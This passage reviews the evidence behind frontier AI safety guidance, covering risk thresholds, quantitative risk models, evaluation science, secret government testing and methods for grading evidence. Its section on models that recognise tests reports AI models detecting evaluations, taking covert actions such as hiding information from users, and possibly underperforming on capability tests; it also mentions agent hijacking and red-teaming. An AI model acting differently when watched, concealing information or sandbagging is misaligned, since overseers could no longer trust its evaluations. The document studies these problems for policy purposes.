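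Companies also respond differently to their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's 2025 framework used them mainly to decide when to withhold a model or stop developing it, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds triggered particular sets of safeguards. They also report that developers often leave out the safety margin that the Code requires. For example, a company that regards a score of 60% as dangerous, and believes that better elicitation could later add 15 points, should act when its own tests show 45%, because by the time they show 60%, users may already be getting 75%.

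### Calculating the risk directly

Campos and colleagues, at the French non-profit SaferAI, propose starting from the harm and working back to the test. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer could set a maximum probability for a described event. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

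The developer would then write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen, and use it to choose two measurable quantities. The key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the AI model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they stop. Once the developer sets the risk tolerance and the threshold for the risk indicator, the risk model determines the minimum level for the control indicator.

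A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *c* be the yearly probability of the harm if there were no safeguards, *s* the share of that risk that the safeguards remove, and *T* the tolerance. The developer stays within its tolerance if

*c*(1 − *s*) ≤ *T*, so *s* ≥ 1 − *T*/*c*

With a risk tolerance of 1% a year, a model whose test scores imply a 5% risk needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of it. If a later model's scores imply a 20% risk, its safeguards have to remove at least 95%. A developer that can't reach the required level has to pause until it can.

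The difficult part is converting a score to *c*. Campos and colleagues suggest using the Delphi method, which surveys experts over several rounds, to decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the benchmark. Unlike most benchmark scores, a score on it would have an agreed practical meaning, though that meaning would be only as good as the experts' judgement.

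Researchers have begun to build such models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues (2025), who select representative scenarios, divide each into a sequence of events, and estimate how likely each event is without AI. They then use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes those likelihoods, and combine the results statistically. They have applied the method to nine scenarios in cybersecurity, which suits it relatively well because criminals attack companies every day and leave records. In another approach, researchers estimate how much AI reduces the cost of the steps that most hinder attackers.

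The main objection is that the result can look much more precise than it is, because AI developers lack the failure data that reactor engineers have, and there is almost none for loss of control. If *c* in the example could be anywhere between 2% and 50%, the safeguards might need to remove anywhere between 50% and 98% of the risk. A developer could choose a convenient value of *c* within that range and present the result as a scientific finding.

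This is a good argument against publishing a single number, but a weaker one for returning to capability thresholds. A developer that uses a threshold also makes a judgement about attackers, safeguards and acceptable harm, but leaves it unstated. If the developer writes down the range for *c* and its reasons, outside experts can say which step seems wrong, and researchers can see which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most.

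If a developer set its own tolerance, a private company would still be deciding how much risk the public bears. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the level through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The agency's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

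### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators usually test for misalignment by placing the model in an invented situation, for example one in which it could reach a goal faster by breaking a rule, and recording what it does. If the model can detect that the situation is a test, it may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 records of AI interactions came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

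*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a paper by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, when they reasoned that they were being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often in its written reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, and the researchers could not say exactly how much.

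The effect on a measurement is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests. It misbehaves at rate *b* in the tests it recognises and at rate *u* in the others. The rate that the evaluators observe is

*rb* + (1 − *r*)*u*

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the evaluators will observe a rate of 1%. With 100,000 trials, they could measure that 1% with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points and still underestimate the rate in ordinary use by a factor of five. They could correct the figure if they knew the recognition rate *r*, but they can't observe it directly. A model may write that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without mentioning it.

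The error could be smaller than this, because a model that often misclassifies real conversations as tests would behave well in those conversations too. A model that behaves differently in a test may also have learned to be cautious with certain kinds of artificial puzzle, rather than be trying to deceive anyone.

Rules that require developers to test for misalignment are generally based on the assumption that tests reveal ordinary behaviour. Once models can recognise tests, a good result is much less informative than a bad one, and it becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. A bad result still shows the developer something the model can do and sometimes does. Using an official threshold such as "no more than 1% of test cases" would mean treating the two results as equally informative.

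The same problem can affect capability tests if a model recognises that it is being tested and performs below its ability. The Code's requirement to minimise deception during evaluations covers this behaviour, but no method is known to eliminate it. Ziosi and colleagues note that more capable systems may make assessments less accurate, particularly when they act as agents. Standards for risk assessment recommend that a company compare its test results with the model's behaviour after release, but this, like other monitoring, comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

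### Missing science and neglected methods

When a developer has no good estimate of a risk, the reason may be that no method exists or that it hasn't used the methods that do. Ziosi and colleagues separate these cases. They went through the steps of risk management for the most capable AI systems, identified 39 open problems, and assigned each to one of three types:

| Type of problem | Number | Examples |
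|---|---|---|
| Researchers have not reached a consensus | 8 | Keeping capability tests valid as models improve; inferring effects in the real world from test results; building risk models that cover enough of the possible paths to harm |
| AI does not fit established risk management | 19 | Tying the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms; combining evaluations, incident reports and uplift studies in one estimate |
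| Organisations do not apply what is known | 12 | Applying acceptance criteria consistently across companies; making outside assessors independent; controlling how companies use new models internally |

The largest group consists of cases where AI does not fit established risk management. It falls between missing science and neglect because other industries have methods, but these depend on conditions that AI doesn't meet. For instance, the hierarchy of controls puts design changes first, and an AI developer can try to follow it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering seems to work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as producing toxic language. The developer therefore can't assume that the earliest measure will be the most reliable, as a machine designer often can.

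The numbers do not measure how much of the difficulty is scientific. Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they warn that an area may have few listed problems because nobody understands it well enough to describe them. A single unsolved problem, such as how to infer real effects from tests, can also undermine many procedures that a company otherwise follows correctly. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Ziosi and colleagues count the lack of comparable baselines for marginal risk as a failure of application, but researchers also disagree about which baseline is best.

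The distinction still helps people who write guidance. No rule can make developers use a valid test of misalignment before someone invents one, but they need no new science to publish the number of attempts behind a score, state their safety margin, or let outside testers report bad results. Many companies already follow some practices of this kind. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) reviewed documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove that the companies carry out their policies, but they make it harder to argue that the measures are impossible.

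Some problems with outside assessment stem from missing science and others from neglect. Testers who can see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks that they could find with access to its internal workings. Wider access also increases the risk of theft, and Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to balance the two. Many early audits also lacked independence because the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block publication of the results. Financial auditing has had similar conflicts of interest for decades, and researchers have proposed remedies such as pooled funding, assessors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

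Companies could also extend their existing procedures to models that they use internally. They often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. If a company tests for dangerous capabilities only just before public release, the test does not reduce the risk during the weeks or months of internal use.

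## How findings and their uncertainty enter official guidance

Officials who write AI guidance seldom run the experiments behind it. They turn other people's findings, which often have wide margins of error, into guidance that a company can follow. The laboratory trial with novices produced an estimated range of 0.74 to 2.62, but a developer reading the guidance has to either release its model or hold it back. Someone has to decide how to handle that uncertainty before the finding becomes guidance.

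### Routes from research to text

Findings reach official guidance most directly when an agency does its own research. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) describes how staff at its testing centre, CAISI, built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented user files, and tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent working there. They also built an automated attacker that keeps improving its attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. They concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand adaptive attackers. An agency that has run such tests knows where its data are weak, but it has the resources for only a few tests.

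Literature reviews cover more research for less money. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, for example, is largely a review of other people's experiments. But a review also inherits the faults of the literature it summarises. If researchers publish only the defences that worked in their own tests, readers of the literature will overestimate how well defences work.

Agencies also ask the public for comment. For the first version of the AI RMF, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. CAISI's request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions. Commenters are good at telling an agency what a requirement would cost and where it would fail in practice, and a few send new research, as the Princeton group did with its reliability tests. But the number of submissions can overstate the amount of independent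 evidence, because many of them may cite the same experiment.

International syntheses aim to review the research once for many governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) is the largest. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to it, and it summarises the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending policies. Officials in a small country can use it instead of reading thousands of papers, but many governments then depend on the same few measurements. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for non-specialists, describes one chart from a single testing organisation as a key reference for the report, so any flaw in that chart would reach many governments at once.

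### Evidence from practitioners

Some knowledge does not appear in papers because the people who have it are busy handling incidents. On 14 May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to discuss what organisations should do when an AI system is involved in an attack or causes harm. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides set out two planned pieces of work, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Participants heard from companies and civil society groups, listened to a panel on who is responsible for AI agents, and then split into groups to work out which existing practices work and which fail. In his talk, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson asked how companies around the world respond to the main AI risks and where their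 management of those risks has gaps.

NIST published the resulting document, Internal Report (IR) 8621, on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice that announced it, the areas for future work include:

- updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents (SP 800-61);
- new resources to help model developers prepare;
- monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents;
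- clarifying who does what among developers, deployers and users.

Workshops are well suited to identifying unclear responsibilities between AI suppliers and the companies that use their models. Suppose a lender's AI assistant leaks a customer's data because of a fault in the supplier's model. The lender may expect the supplier to investigate, while the supplier has no access to the lender's logs and expects the lender to do it. An engineer who has dealt with this problem can quickly explain it to NIST, whereas a benchmark would not have revealed it.

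A workshop is a poor way to find out how often incidents happen, since people choose whether to attend and what to admit. Suppose 40% of developers have had a serious incident, but only a quarter of those send someone who will talk about it, while three quarters of the other developers attend. The share of incidents among those who speak is then

(0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 18%

which is less than half the true figure. Inviting 4,000 people would not correct it. NIST presents IR 8621 as a report on stakeholders' perspectives, and readers should use it that way.

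The first guidance on the subject came out in October, before the workshop report. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, such as validating the monitoring tools themselves and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The agencies explicitly based these on existing cybersecurity guidance. NIST's staff had known the workshop participants' views since May, so the workshop may well have influenced the guidance, but outside readers in October had no record of the workshop to compare the practices with.

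NIST has used the same route for its planned profile on cybersecurity and AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* that workshop participants raised the problem of keeping the profile stable over time.

### Five ways to treat an uncertain finding

Once a finding has reached the drafters, they can do five things with its uncertainty. The table gives a clause for each.

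| Treatment | Where | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| State it openly | Summary of the AI RMF, on complex AI systems | "difficult to detect and respond to failures when they occur" |
| Turn it into a duty to document | AI RMF, MEASURE 1.1 | "will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented" |
| Leave it to the state of the art | EU AI Act, Article 8 | "the generally acknowledged state of the art" |
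| Fix a threshold | EU AI Act, Article 51, for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "presumed to have high impact capabilities" |
| Drop the subject | White House AI Action Plan, on revising the AI RMF | "eliminate references to misinformation" |

How drafters handle a finding determines who has to deal with its uncertainty. For example, some models recognise tests and behave better in them. Drafters could warn readers about this, but only careful companies would then adjust their tests. They could require every developer to record whether its model seemed to recognise the tests, which would document the problem without preventing it. They could refer to the state of the art, which would oblige developers to use the best available countermeasures, even if those work poorly. They could also set a threshold, such as counting a test only if the model recognises fewer than 10% of the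 cases, and so decide for themselves how much recognition is acceptable. If they leave the finding out, most readers will never learn of the problem.

Thresholds are the easiest form of guidance to enforce, but they obscure the most uncertainty. The EU AI Act treats a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations differently from one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, though few people would claim that danger begins between those figures. Legislators used computation because they needed a measure that companies could check before training finished. The threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the computation each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about 10²⁴ in 2026 and fall well below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission adjust the figure, but someone has to notice that it needs adjusting.

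Dropping a subject from guidance can be a scientific judgement or a political one. NIST left speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile because there was no empirical evidence for them, and it told readers why. The Action Plan's instruction to drop misinformation did not depend on any finding that it had become less of a problem. Someone who read only the final text could not tell the two kinds of omission apart unless the drafters explained them.

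### How fast the evidence ages

Even a well-judged sentence in official guidance can go out of date as AI models improve. The best-known measure of how quickly they improve comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

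In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If *D* is the doubling time, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/*D*)

The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, 17 months before December 2026. At METR's current rate of doubling every 3.6 months, growth over that period would be a factor of 2^(17/3.6) ≈ 26. A drafter who allowed for progress in July 2025 by assuming a doubling every seven months would have expected a factor of 2^(17/7) ≈ 5.4, which would be too low by a factor of almost five.

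METR's own measurements rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The similarity to 26 is partly a coincidence, because this rise took 20 months and not 17. A 27-fold increase in 20 months means an average doubling time of

20 / log₂ 27 ≈ 4.2 months

which is somewhat slower than 3.6. One explanation is that progress sped up during the period. Another is that the tasks changed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so they could not have measured a horizon of 27 hours. METR obtained that figure on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a different set of tasks might have given a noticeably different one. The direction is not in doubt, but the factor of 26 is a rough illustration and shouldn't go into anyone's risk calculation.

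A horizon 26 times longer also doesn't mean 26 times the risk, for the same reason that a big gain at one step of an attack can leave the whole attack unlikely. Progress has probably been uneven, too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

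The UK AI Security Institute's tests show how quickly AI models are improving at hacking, a skill close to programming. The institute has models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. The networks had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show how they would do against a real company. Still, guidance written in the spring that assumed no model could compromise such a network would have been wrong by December.

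Different parts of a framework therefore go out of date at different speeds. The definition of equalised odds and the arithmetic of failure-free trials will still hold in ten years, but statements about what models can't do may hold for only months. If a drafter judges that such a statement stays usable until the time horizon has quadrupled, it will last two doublings, or about seven months at the current rate. By comparison, NIST's document on benchmark evaluations has been in draft for ten months.

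The Code of Practice has held up better than the factor of 26 might suggest, because its drafters mostly described a procedure and left the tests and tiers to the companies. The scores, thresholds and experiments with last year's models that companies supply do go out of date. Listing the date and the models used for each would help readers judge how much to trust it now.

### Influences other than research

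Governments also change guidance for reasons unrelated to research findings. For example, the AI Action Plan's order to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF appears in a passage about protecting free speech. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work, and it's unclear whether it will delete a few words or rewrite the items on fairness and harmful bias, which are based on a large body of measurement research. Either way, lenders could still use the same methods to test for unequal treatment, and American law on discrimination in lending would still apply to them.

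An elected government is entitled to decide which risks its agencies work on, but it is a problem if readers mistake the omission of a risk for a scientific conclusion. The plan also directs research. It asks NIST to study whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points, and NIST has published results. Politics can therefore affect the evidence available to later drafters as well as the text of the guidance.

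The White House's own testing framework, created by an executive order in June 2026, raises a different problem because only a small group of people can read it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security officials build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and set a classified threshold. If a model meets the threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

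The administration announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost nothing was legible in the 132 pages the government first released.

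On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records about its AI framework, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, and cited grave damage to national security as one of its grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

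Keeping the test items secret can be defended, because developers could train their models on published items and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But neither reason explains why the government can't publish how many attempts each model gets, how often the test misses a dangerous model, or why the threshold is set where it is. Some of those details might reveal too much, but probably not all of them.

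As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already work with the security agencies and do not depend on developers' money. This would protect the secrets while giving someone other than the NSA a chance to catch mistakes. The checks would take some time and money, which seems justified because the test can delay a release by a month.

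Officials have meanwhile kept adding requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### How much evidence should come before rules

People who accept all the findings so far can still disagree about whether those findings justify a rule. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while one that waits may leave people unprotected.

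Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against requiring too much evidence before regulating. They argue that evidence accumulates unevenly, because familiar and easily measured harms produce more of it than new ones and because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, however large they are. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

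The argument about uneven evidence is the better of the two. The history of tobacco and fossil fuels shows that an industry can use this tactic successfully. But these cases are famous because the dangers were real, so we can't use them to estimate how often demanding evidence has prevented a pointless rule.

Others think governments are already tempted to regulate on guesswork. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines three ways a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will wipe out humanity. It argues that no past cases are similar enough to help, and that no theory lets forecasters calculate the probability, as physics does for an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, but experts' estimates differ enormously, and there is no record of similar predictions to show whose judgement is reliable. Narayanan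 and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base costly restrictions on such estimates, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This argument is convincing about extinction, but less so about the nearer risks that most frameworks cover. For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute can watch a model break into a network. A developer's estimate of that risk may be poor, but it isn't speculation in the way that an estimate of extinction risk is.

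Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, look for policies that also produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that the first aim of regulation should be to learn about the risks, and their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting incidents and having independent experts assess them. Narayanan is also one of Bommasani's co-authors, so the camps are less separate than they sound in the debate.

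Such measures attract people who disagree about the risk, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a rule costs companies $50 million a year and halves the chance of a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack without it is above 1%. Suppose also that officials think this chance is either 0.2% or 3%, and consider the two equally likely.

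- If the chance is 3%, the rule prevents $150 million of expected damage and gains $100 million after costs.
- If the chance is 0.2%, it prevents $10 million and loses $40 million.

Adopting the rule without more information would gain an average of $30 million a year. If officials knew the true chance of an attack, they would adopt the rule only when it was worthwhile, and the average gain would be $50 million a year. The information is worth up to $20 million a year, even though incident reports and audits may not prevent any attacks themselves. People can accept this without agreeing on the probability, as long as they agree that it could plausibly be above or below 1%.

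The example also shows that the real disagreement is over what can be undone later. Suppose a year of reporting would settle the question. If officials can easily repeal the rule, they should adopt it now and collect the evidence while it applies. If the rule would be permanent, adopting it now gains $30 million every year, while waiting gains nothing in the first year and an average of $50 million in each later year, so waiting yields more in total after two and a half years. People who fear premature rules tend to assume that rules are permanent. Recent experience only partly supports that assumption, since Colorado replaced its AI law within two years and the EU postponed its main duties before they began. People who fear delay tend to worry about a harm that no later rule could undo, and the averages in this example are of little use in that case.

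In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. His objections included that it singled out models by their cost and computation rather than by the risk of their actual use. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers. But they must report critical incidents to the state, so California will have records it did not have during the debate over SB 1047.

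Congress is considering three bills that, according to Hashim and colleagues, would each have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish evaluations for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model could be released. A regulator with that power could demand evidence that developers can withhold under today's voluntary frameworks, but it would also have to decide what to do with a model that passes a test with an unknown error rate.

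## Checking whether guidance is backed by evidence

If a regulator blocks AI models that fail an official test, people outside the agency need a way to find out what evidence supports that test. They can learn a good deal from the published text. A separate question is whether organisations that follow the text cause less harm, and a report published by NIST outlines a possible way to study this for AI standards.

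### Tracing each recommendation to its evidence

To trace guidance to its evidence, a checker first splits the document into separate recommendations and lists the factual claims each one depends on. The checker then reads what the drafters cite for each claim and records the evidence as direct, indirect or absent. Evidence is direct if someone tested the claim on the kind of system the recommendation covers, and indirect if the test involved a different system, setting or outcome. It is absent if the drafters cite nothing or the source doesn't address the claim.

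A convenient example is the advice that NIST published with Vassilev's article: red teams should keep attacking guardrails, and developers should keep fixing them. It depends on at least three claims:

| Claim | Evidence in Vassilev's argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some hostile prompts will get past any set of guardrails | A proof about an idealised checker | Indirect |
| Skilled people can find such prompts | A public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded | Direct |
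| Fixing what red teams find makes later attacks more expensive | The proof, which does not address cost | Absent |

An organisation that pays for a red team relies mostly on the third claim. The rating "absent" means that no support was offered for that claim. The claim may still be true, and NIST's staff could test it by running their automated attacker before and after a round of fixes.

A citation can also be sound but indirect. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the statistical advice in NIST's draft on benchmark tests draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, an established guide to uncertainty in all kinds of measurements. NIST's later report on 22 language models is more direct evidence, because NIST applied the statistical methods to the systems that the draft covers.

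Outsiders can't check some of the support for that draft. NIST says the recommended practices reflect its testing centre's experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research in measurement science. That experience may be better evidence than anything in the literature, but a checker can't look it up and would have to record it as absent.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) traces sources on a much larger scale. It covers 1,539 pages of guidance on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico, and matches 5,351 references to 328 sources. Five sources were each cited in at least half of the 36 documents: two federal privacy laws, the US Department of Education, and the education non-profits TeachAI and ISTE.

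This method records which sources the drafters relied on, but not whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. For example, a privacy law can support a duty to protect pupils' data, but it isn't evidence that an AI tutor helps them learn. The drafters mentioned personalised learning as a use for AI in 86% of the documents, but Memon and colleagues found that they gave no examples of software that provides it.

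Tracing also depends on the checker's judgement. In a separate part of the study, two of the researchers answered yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it covered data privacy. They agreed 86% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A language model then flagged 145 of their 1,080 answers as possible errors, and the researchers changed 60 of them, about 6% of the total. It is harder to decide whether an experiment counts as direct evidence than whether a document mentions privacy, so checkers would probably disagree more often.

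### Grading the evidence as medicine does

Tracing shows what evidence the drafters used, but judging how good that evidence is takes a second step. Medicine has a widely used method for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization and others use when writing guidelines.

A GRADE panel first writes a precise question that specifies the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. It then rates the certainty of the evidence on that outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. The panel can lower the rating for any of five reasons, or raise it, for instance when the effect is very large.

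The panel separately decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak, based on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. A panel can therefore make a strong recommendation on poor evidence, though GRADE reserves this for a few situations, such as when a treatment might prevent a likely death.

Suppose a panel graded the evidence for red-teaming in this way. It might ask whether chatbots suffer fewer successful attacks after release if the developer first has a red team attack them and then fixes what it finds. The panel might consider the two evaluations in which adaptive attackers defeated ten and thirteen defences, and the public competition. None of these was a randomised trial of red-teaming, so the evidence would start with a rating of low.

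| Reason for downgrading | Meaning | Illustrative judgement on red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran a study could have distorted its result | Serious: the two research teams did not choose their targets at random |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree for no clear reason | Not serious: attackers mostly succeeded in all three |
| Indirectness | The systems, people or outcomes differ from those in the question | Very serious: the studies measured whether attacks worked, and not whether fixes stopped later ones |
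| Imprecision | The data are too few for a narrow estimate | Serious: nobody has estimated the size of the benefit |
| Publication bias | Studies with disappointing results stay unpublished | Suspected: a team that fails to break a defence has less to publish |

The certainty of the evidence for red-teaming would be very low, but the panel could still strongly recommend it for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the test costs little compared with the possible damage. For a lender's assistant that only copies figures into fixed fields, the panel might make a weak recommendation and leave the choice to the lender. Readers would then know that the benefit is unproven in both cases and that the recommendations differ in strength because the stakes differ.

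The laboratory trial with novices would rate higher. Because it was randomised, its evidence on whether AI helps beginners would start at "high". A panel would probably lower that to "low", taking off one level for imprecision, since the range of possible effects was so wide, and another for indirectness, since the trial used models from 2025. Evidence about AI models becomes less direct with each new release, whereas a trial of a blood pressure drug can stay relevant for decades.

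Under GRADE, much of the evidence behind AI guidance would probably rate low or very low, so the grades might not separate good advice from bad. GRADE is also a poor fit for advice based on mathematics. No randomised trial is needed to show that 100 successful test cases cannot establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Some people in AI policy have asked for something similar. SIIA, an American software industry association, suggested that NIST label practices for managing misuse risk "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance for them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine learning conference take on this role, cites GRADE's framework for moving from evidence to decisions.

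Better research would also raise the grades. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI researchers to register their plans before an experiment, which would reduce the risk of bias; run studies with more statistical power, which would reduce imprecision; and publish negative results, which would reduce publication bias. None of these would reduce indirectness, the main weakness in the red-teaming example.

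### Comparing documents with one another

A checker with no time to trace and grade every recommendation might look for those that appear in many documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) makes such a comparison possible. It covers 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, and California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, and sorted 815 of them into 23 groups. The largest groups were:

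- testing and auditing (127 mitigations)
- risk management (125)
- data governance (57)
- monitoring after deployment (50)
- disclosure of risks (44)

Measures to align models with human goals and values were rare. The researchers warn that how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations use it. For each mitigation they recorded an identifier, a name and a description, but no evidence that it works. Many of the source documents did not specify which risk a mitigation was for.

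Broad categories can also make agreement look greater than it is. "Testing and auditing" includes red-teaming, benchmarks, outside audits and rewards for finding bugs, so two drafters who both recommend testing could have entirely different tests in mind. The MIT researchers also point to a 2023 survey that asked AI experts about 50 safety practices. Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%, although risk management is one of the most common recommendations.

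The researchers had planned to rely heavily on language models to extract the mitigations, but the models missed some, merged others and occasionally invented one, so the team checked the entries against the original documents by hand.

Even precise agreement is good evidence only if the drafters reached it independently. Suppose drafters include a useful measure 60% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time, and a checker initially thinks a measure equally likely to be either. If five drafters independently include it, the odds that it is useful rise to

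(0.6 / 0.3)⁵ = 32 to 1

or about 97%. If four of them copied the fifth, there is really only one judgement. The odds are then 2 to 1, or 67%, however many more drafters copy the text.

Copying is common among the 36 school documents. Memon and colleagues report that 28 of them cited TeachAI, which publishes model guidance. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. The researchers found 6,239 overlapping ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences when they compared the states' documents with TeachAI's text. States also borrowed from one another. They cited other states' work 61 times, and in 8 of those cases they openly adopted something specific, as when North Dakota used North Carolina's implementation roadmap.

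However, two-thirds of the sources appeared in only one document, and an average pair shared about an eighth of the sources that either cited, so the documents were not all copies. The drafters agreed most on subjects that the law already covers, such as data privacy, which appeared in 97% of the documents. Shared laws explain that agreement without any copying, but they are not evidence that a particular privacy measure works.

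The MIT comparison may have a similar problem. Its researchers started with documents they already knew and found more partly by following references, which tends to bring in documents that cite one another. A checker should therefore compare the wording and citations of documents that agree, and count those with a common source only once. For example, the international network's advice on benchmark tests relies so much on NIST's draft that the two should not be counted separately.

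### Public comment as a test

When an agency publishes a draft, critics can point out weak evidence before the text is final. NIST asked useful questions about its benchmark draft, such as which practices were established, which were still emerging, and what was incorrect, but said it did not plan to publish the answers. Outsiders can read only the comments that commenters release themselves, unless someone obtains the others through a public records request. For a different draft on evaluation, released in August 2026, NIST said it "may release comments".

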